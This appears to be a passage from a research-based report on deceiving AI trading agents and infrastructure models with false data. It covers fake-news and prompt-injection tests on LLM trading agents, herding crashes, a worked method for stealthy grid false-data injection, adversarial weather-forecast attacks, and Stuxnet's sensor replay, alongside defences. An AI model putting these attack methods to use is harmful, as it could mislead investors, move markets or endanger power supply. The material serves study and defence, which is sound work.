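The second false report had a much smaller effect. On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared an image, probably AI-generated, of black smoke beside a building supposedly near the Pentagon. Several of the accounts had paid for verification badges, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. Russia's RT also shared the image and later deleted its post. The Dow Jones index fell about 80 points, or roughly 0.2%, between 10:06 and 10:10, and had recovered by 10:13. The local fire department said there had been no explosion.

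Nobody has publicly established who made the image. RT's post shows that a state outlet helped to spread it, but RT may have been as careless as the other accounts. Nor has anyone shown that trading software caused the fall. A change of 0.2% is common, and the main reason to blame the image is the timing.

Wang and Saxena tested how today's models would react to these hoaxes and two older ones. One was a fake press release about the technology company Emulex in 2000, which cost it $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. The other was a 2022 tweet from a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly. The table shows how often each model decided to sell.

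| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |

The AP tweet in this test referred to "the President". When the tweet named Obama, as the original did, Gemini usually recognised the hoax and sold only 28% of the time. The 2013 hoax was apparently in its training data, which would not help it detect a new one. Luna was more cautious and nearly always replied that the AP and Pentagon reports needed confirmation. But it sold in 77% of cases after the unsourced report of an investigation, so its caution didn't depend on how good the evidence was.

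### Experiments on trading models

Researchers deceived market models before anyone used language models to trade. Xie and colleagues tested three models that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall. They added a copy of a real tweet to the input, with one word changed. For example, a tweet about the mining company BHP said details were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Replacing "filled" with "exercised" in the copy switched the prediction from a rise to a fall.

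Such copies reversed 12–20% of the predictions that the models had got right, compared with 5–12% for random changes. In a simulation of about two years, an investor who started with $10,000 and followed one model lost money either way, ending with about $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it. The researchers chose the words using the models' internal workings, which an outsider usually couldn't access.

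Attackers can deceive a language-model agent by inventing news in plain English. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, mostly from an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model. Fake financial news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for instructions such as "ignore previous instructions". Two short reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, worked on every stock in every run.

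When Wang and Saxena removed the named source or the urgent phrasing from the fake arrest report, it no longer changed any decisions, though they tested this on only one stock. A fake report was just as effective when mixed with 240 ordinary headlines, but none of those headlines contradicted it.

Newer models were not reliably safer. The strongest attacks changed GPT-5's decisions in 45% of tests. Fake reports that the researchers had marked as adversarial never changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, but the same reports changed them 46% of the time when they looked like ordinary headlines.

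Changing an agent's trades doesn't always cost its owner money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, using accounts that started with $10,000. Repeated false bad news left the accounts $309 worse off on average, while repeated false good news left them $1,309 better off because it made the agent buy while most of the stocks were rising.

Other tests found larger losses under different conditions:

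- Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave an agent $5,000 to trade about 100 American stocks over one past month. It made 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with fake news. It made 7.81% with no news at all, so the fake news cost it less than half of that profit.
- Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, planted negative posts about Apple in a month of data from 2021. When 15% of the posts that the system read were fake, its return for the month fell by 0.6 percentage points. At 75%, it fell by 4.4 points. A single agent without specialised helpers lost 5–6 points at every level.
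- *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an attack that altered one day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 at worst. In another test, 26.7% of fake news items changed the agent's trade.

One month is too short to measure such losses well. Yan and colleagues conclude that an agent with a fixed sequence of steps resisted fake news better because it still made 5.83%. But the same type of agent made only about 1% without an attack in their other experiments, so the difference between the two agents may be partly luck.

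All these tests replayed old prices, so the agents' orders could not move the market. A state that wanted instability would care more about how many people sold at once than about one investor's losses. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a false report could lead an account with $20,000 to trade about $16,000 of shares. If 10,000 such accounts made the same trade, their orders would total $160 million. The attacker would need only a public post that the accounts' agents read, but could not know beforehand how many agents would read it.

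False prices can also deceive an agent, but supplying them requires more access. Yan and colleagues replaced the tool that supplied an agent's prices with one that showed Microsoft's shares falling 61% in a day. The agent spent most of its cash on apparent bargains, then sold everything when the false prices rose. To do this to a real investor, an attacker would have to compromise the investor's data supplier or software, perhaps through a malicious package. The attacker could instead place misleading orders on the exchange, but that takes money and a broker, and leaves records.

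### The claim about March 2025

The Atlantic Council's June 2026 article *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* makes the broadest argument that states will attack markets this way. It coins the term "AI-enabled financial operations" for campaigns that use financial disruption to weaken an opponent's political will. These campaigns could combine ransomware, false rumours, bets on falling share prices and poisoned data.

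The article offers one incident as evidence that states or others already poison trading models. It says that in March 2025 several Western financial institutions noticed unusual automated trading that suggested somebody had subtly altered their data. It names no institution or suspect, and says that "the details remain confidential".

No known public source corroborates this claim. The article cites no regulator's notice, company filing or technical report, though any of these could have supported the claim without revealing much. Unusual trading also has many ordinary causes, such as a faulty data feed, a software update or a rival's new strategy. The article first says the events suggested poisoning, then that they demonstrate a form of financial warfare. Even if every detail were true, the account would not show that a state was responsible. On the four-level scale, the claim is an unverified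 report of an effect from an unknown cause.

The better-documented parts of the argument concern other activities, such as theft. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. These thefts are strong evidence that a state will attack financial companies for money, but stealing cryptocurrency doesn't involve deceiving a trading model. The article's scenarios, such as a ransomware attack timed to coincide with bets against regional banks, are hypothetical.

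An attacker might be able to do damage without causing a crash, by making banks stop trusting their models. The banks would then fall back on slower checks, which would cost them money and might make trading harder for everyone. A convincing rumour that the models had been poisoned could achieve some of this.

Hershkovitz warns that the effects of poisoned credit, fraud and trading models would look like a change in economic conditions rather than a hack. If so, the theory is hard to test, because any odd price movement could count as evidence. Investigators would need records of what data each model received and where it came from. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that studies of how agents use data rarely keep such records for each decision.

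### What regulators have said

The Bank of England is more worried about AI agents acting alike than about any particular attacker. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that the Bank would test for herding that could worsen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). The committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, which the Bank disputed.

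In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) urged central banks to prepare before a technological surprise tests the financial system. Computer Weekly quotes Breeden's warning that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding.

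In its November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed correlated trading among the main risks, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor-quality models and data. It also warned that generative AI could help people spread disinformation in markets.

These warnings make the threat from states more plausible, because a market full of similar agents would be easier to disrupt, but they are not evidence that a state has tried to disrupt one. A true but alarming report could cause the same rush to sell.

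### Trading halts and checks across sources

American exchanges already pause trading in large stocks when their prices move too fast. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a pause began if the price stayed for 15 seconds at a limit 5% above or below its five-minute average. The false report of an investigation never triggered a pause in 300 runs, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

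The researchers then tried controls on the agents themselves. The table shows the average price fall with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek.

| Control | False report | Large sale, no false report | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents act on a report only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
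| Agents stop trading after losing 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents' orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Freezing orders worked best overall because it didn't depend on why the price fell. Its drawback is that agents can trigger a freeze through ordinary trading. In a calm hour, this happened an average of 0.6 times with the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with the Gemini agents.

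A loss limit has to stop an agent from trading rather than make it sell. When Wang and Saxena used stop-loss orders, the first sales triggered other agents' stop-losses, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Existing rules may not prevent this kind of crash. American brokers must block orders above preset limits, but one investor's sale of 300 shares would usually be well below those limits.

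Checking a second source stopped the false report completely in the simulation, but only because no second source repeated it. A state that controls several outlets could supply that second source. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Checking only who published a report would probably have failed in all four hoaxes, which came from a hijacked news account, a press-release service and accounts with verification badges.

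Adding AI agents to review the news protects against false reports only in some arrangements. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, three analysts reported separately to a fourth agent, which combined their views before a trader acted. This cut the attacks' success rate from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, the rate stayed at 74%, because they persuaded one another to accept the false report.

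Euronext reports that Breeden considers human approval of every trade unlikely to be realistic. The Bank of England is considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash.

Waiting for confirmation can also lose a fund money, because true news often appears in one place first and the fund may sell too late. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring an agent to have more evidence for larger trades. The agent could then sell a few shares on an unconfirmed report of an arrest, and the rest only when the company or the police confirm it.

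## False data in power grids and other infrastructure

The software that monitors a power grid can check its data for errors, because electricity follows physical laws and readings from different meters should agree. In 2009 researchers showed that an attacker who altered the right group of meters together could get false readings past this check. Hackers linked to Russia have since cut off power in Ukraine and attacked Polish energy sites by taking over or destroying equipment, but there is no public evidence that they deceived an AI system.

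### Advice and automatic control

The US agency CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The guidance lists ways AI helps run industrial equipment. It counts even traditional statistical modelling, which infrastructure companies have used for many years, as AI. Machine-learning models are mostly used close to the equipment, while language models are mostly used in the company's offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

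The table shows how a power company might use AI and what false data could do.

| Use | Who or what acts on the output | Possible result of false data |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Staff or software that schedule power stations for the next day | Too few or too many power stations running |
| Detecting faults | An operator who receives an alert | A missed fault or a needless shutdown |
| Planning maintenance | An engineer who decides when to repair a machine | Early replacement or an unexpected breakdown |
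| Advising operators | An operator who can accept or reject a recommendation | A wasteful or unsafe setting |
| Controlling equipment | A local controller that acts at once | A wrong setting before anyone notices |

Whether an AI system advises operators or controls equipment directly matters more than the type of model it uses. If a maintenance model wrongly predicts that a generator will fail within 30 days, an engineer can inspect the generator before replacing anything. When a controller acts on false readings, nobody has the chance to check them first, and CISA warns that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice them.

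Demand forecasts fall in between. A person can overrule one but can check it only against other forecasts and similar past days, because tomorrow's demand can't be measured yet.

### How false readings can agree with one another

A grid's control centre receives readings from many meters, each slightly inaccurate. State estimation combines these readings into a single best estimate of the grid's condition, including how much power each line carries. Operators use this estimate to decide, for example, whether to raise a power station's output. The calculation involves no machine learning, so it counts as AI only in CISA's broad sense. But inaccurate readings could also cause errors in a machine-learning model that relied on the same meters.

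Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, gave the full version of an attack they had first published in 2009. They described the grid with simplified, linear equations:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the state of the grid, z is the list of meter readings and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers, based on the grid's layout, that determines what each meter should read in a given state. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then compares the actual readings with those the estimate predicts. If the differences, z − Hx̂, are too large overall, it reports bad data.

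Suppose two meters measure the power on a line carrying 100 megawatts. They are equally accurate, so the software estimates the power by averaging their readings. If an attacker changes one reading to 90, the estimate becomes 95. Both readings are then 5 megawatts away from the estimate, which is far more than normal, so the software raises an alarm. If the attacker changes both readings to 90, the estimate is also 90 and there is no alarm. If the line's safe limit were 95 megawatts, the operators would think the line was safe while it was overloaded.

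In a whole grid, the attacker chooses a false change in the state, c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best estimate then moves by exactly c, and the differences become:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack leaves these differences unchanged, so if the unaltered readings would have passed the check, the false ones pass too. In the two-meter example, c is −10, and both readings fall by 10.

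In a simulated grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues' attack could usually falsify one chosen quantity by altering only 10 meters.

Getting the necessary knowledge and access is harder. The attacker must know H, which changes whenever a line fails or is shut down for maintenance. False readings calculated from yesterday's layout might contradict one another today, and normally only the control centre has the current layout. The attacker must also tamper with the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or change the readings before the software uses them.

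Even with this access, the attack may not work as planned. The linear equations become inaccurate for large grids, although Liu and colleagues cite later work that uses more realistic equations. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong. But the software has to tolerate small errors, which lets an attacker make the false readings slightly more extreme.

Operators can defeat the attack by protecting some of the meters so that nobody can alter their readings. In the two-meter example, protecting either one is enough, because the attacker can change only the other, which again leaves readings of 100 and 90. In a whole grid, operators must be able to calculate the grid's state from the protected meters alone. Any false state would then contradict at least one of them. The simulated grid has 299 unknown quantities in the linear model, so protecting 299 well-chosen meters, about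 27% of the total, would be enough. Protecting meters doesn't help if the attacker changes the readings after they reach the control centre.

### Altered demand forecasts

An attacker can distort a utility's demand forecasts without breaking into its systems, because utilities often get their weather data from another company. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, trained three neural networks to forecast Switzerland's electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and the weather. Their attacker could change only the temperature forecasts, by up to 4°F (about 2°C), and did not know the models' weights. In one version of the attack, the attacker had the same historical data as the utility. In the other, the attacker could send inputs to the model and see the forecasts it produced.

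| Model | Average error, unaltered data | Attacker with historical data | Attacker who can query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with longer memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Chen and colleagues then simulated a grid that used the altered forecasts to decide which power stations to run the next day. When the attacker raised the forecasts, the grid ran more power stations than it needed. On some days the extra cost was four or five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000.

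Lowering the forecasts was more dangerous. The grid had to cut off some customers on 19 of 70 simulated days with one method of attack and 22 with the other. The forecasts could be more than 1,000 megawatts too low, while the grid kept only 3% of forecast demand, less than 300 megawatts, in reserve.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real grid. The simulated grid had only seven generators, and on 86–90% of days they could not follow changes in demand quickly enough, which suggests it was unusually inflexible. A real operator can revise the forecast during the day, import power or start a fast generator. However, Chen and colleagues left out limits on how much power each line can carry, and expected the effects to be worse with those included.

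The models were probably part of the problem. A 4°F difference in temperature is unlikely to change real demand by a tenth, so the models seem to have overreacted to unusual temperature patterns. Before using a model, a utility could test for this weakness by making small changes to the inputs and checking whether the forecast changes sharply. It could also compare temperatures from two weather services, although an attacker might keep the false temperatures within the range by which the services normally differ.

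Newer studies extend the idea to other decisions:

- *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) considers altered weather data while a utility is restoring power after an outage. A bad forecast is especially awkward then, because the utility has to decide how many customers it can safely reconnect.
- *Mind the Intention* (2026) examines backdoors in the forecasting models that local grids use, which could in principle lie dormant until a crisis, as Hershkovitz fears. It also cites experiments in which attacks on solar power forecasts undermined the secure and economic running of a grid.
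- *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) tests forecasts of electricity prices. Stronger alterations caused larger errors but were also easier to detect.

An attacker might also be able to alter weather forecasts. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that small, precisely chosen changes to observations can alter how AI models such as Google DeepMind's GenCast predict extreme weather. Governments share weather observations, so a state could in principle supply false ones from its own stations without breaking into any computer systems. However, weather services check observations against neighbouring ones, and a state that controlled only its own stations would have less freedom to alter observations than the attacker in the experiment.

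### What states have done to industrial systems

Malware supplied false information in two of the five best-documented operations against industrial systems. Public accounts of the five do not describe attackers deceiving an AI system.

| Operation | Usual or suspected attribution | Who or what received false information |
|---|---|---|
| fast16, from 2005 | United States | Users of engineering software |
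| Stuxnet, from 2007 or earlier | United States and Israel | Plant operators, alarm software and control software |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Russia | None reported |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Russia | None reported |
| Poland, December 2025 | Russia | None reported |

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for false data injection. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two different attacks in its code. The earlier one closed valves so that pressure would build up in Iran's uranium centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the alarm software. The plant's own control program kept running but also received the false readings.

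The later attack changed the centrifuges' speed and did not replay any readings, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the normal control program, so a screen would have kept showing the last speed from before the attack. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause.

The replayed readings came from normal operation, so they agreed with one another, like the false readings in Liu and colleagues' attack. An AI system that checked them for faults could therefore have missed the replay. But real sensor readings never repeat exactly, so software that checked for repetition could have detected the loop.

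fast16 is older than Stuxnet but became public only in 2026. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) explains that the malware altered the results of high-precision calculations. The closest matches the researchers found were three programs that engineers used for work such as crash tests, structural analysis and modelling water. An engineer could normally catch the errors by repeating a calculation on another computer, but fast16 spread through the network so that other computers would give the same wrong answer.

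Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, writes that a state almost certainly created the Fast16 malware, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. SentinelLABS found its name in a leaked list of other malware that NSA hackers were told to leave alone. This fits an American origin, though the list might also have included allies' malware. Fast16 altered ordinary software, but the same approach could falsify an AI model's output without changing its weights.

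The attacks in Ukraine were more direct. On 23 December 2015, attackers used stolen passwords to operate power companies' control systems remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) adds that the attackers breached three companies and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack* reports that the companies restored power within a few hours. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia, and CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* names the hacking group Sandworm as the suspect.

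A year later, attackers used malware called CRASHOVERRIDE against a substation in Kyiv, as the security company Dragos confirmed in its report *CRASHOVERRIDE*. The malware could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015, according to Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*. But the blackout was brief, and *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive". Dragos also found that the attackers had tried and failed to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when there is a fault. Damage to those relays might have done more harm than the blackout, since they protect a line even when the control centre has wrong information about it.

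The Polish attacks took place on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged controllers at the farms, which lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating power. At the heating plant, security software blocked malware designed to destroy data.

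In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and the heat stayed on.

Data from the Polish farms stopped arriving, but no report says that any of it was false. Any forecasting or monitoring model that relied on it would have had missing inputs, which are much easier to notice than plausible but wrong ones.

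Investigators disagree about which group carried out the Polish attacks. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped heavily with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this group has been linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, but that the companies ESET and Dragos blamed, with moderate confidence, a different group.

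### Simpler ways to cause a blackout

These cases suggest why a state would rarely choose false data injection. Someone who can change readings inside a control centre may well be able to open circuit breakers too, as the attackers did in 2015. Opening a breaker cuts off power immediately, while a false reading does nothing until a person or program makes a bad decision based on it, and other safety equipment may still prevent damage.

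Direct attacks also require less knowledge of the grid. At the Polish farms, many controllers still had their default passwords, and the remote access systems didn't require a second form of identification. A state that can get in this way has little reason to calculate a consistent set of false readings. If coding models write insecure code for control systems, as CrowdStrike found in its Tibet test, direct attacks could become even easier.

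Attackers who get into a grid's systems may still be unable to cause a large blackout. CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish power system unstable at the time. To destabilise a grid, a state would have to hit more important sites or many more small ones, whether it used false data or another method.

False data is more attractive to a state that wants to remain hidden. A blackout is obvious, whereas Stuxnet's earlier attack seems to have been designed to wear out centrifuges slowly, in a plant where they often broke anyway. A series of bad demand forecasts could similarly look like the result of a poor model or unusual weather. A state might also use false readings to hide a direct attack from operators until the damage was done.

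### Official advice on AI in industrial control

CISA and its partners advise companies to ask first whether they need AI, since an established technology may do the job with less risk. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. They also advise companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

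A person in the loop is a weak defence against false data if that person sees only the same data. During Stuxnet's earlier attack, the operators' screens showed normal readings. CISA's advice to check AI output against other sensors is more useful. An independent sensor works like a protected meter, because the attacker has to falsify it too. CISA's examples include vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the operators' own senses. Langner thinks staff should eventually have been able to hear the later Stuxnet attack, because whole groups of centrifuges slowed almost to a stop and sped up again.

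The agencies also recommend sending data out of the industrial network for an AI system to analyse, without giving the system permanent access to the network. This would stop an intruder from using the AI system to reach the equipment, but the system could still give bad advice based on false readings. Companies should therefore also set safe limits for equipment, watch for unusual behaviour, and record what the AI system received and recommended. Investigators could then use those records to check whether a strange recommendation came from a bad model or from altered data.

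Companies may not know they have AI to protect, because suppliers increasingly build it into industrial devices. CISA suggests that contracts require suppliers to disclose any AI features, explain where the models run and let the operator switch the AI off. A power company could then find out, for instance, whether a new controller only predicts changes in the grid's frequency or also acts on its predictions.

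Switching to manual control works only if staff still know how to run the equipment themselves. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills, so companies need to keep training staff to work without AI. The small Polish plant might not have recovered as quickly if its operators had lost those skills.
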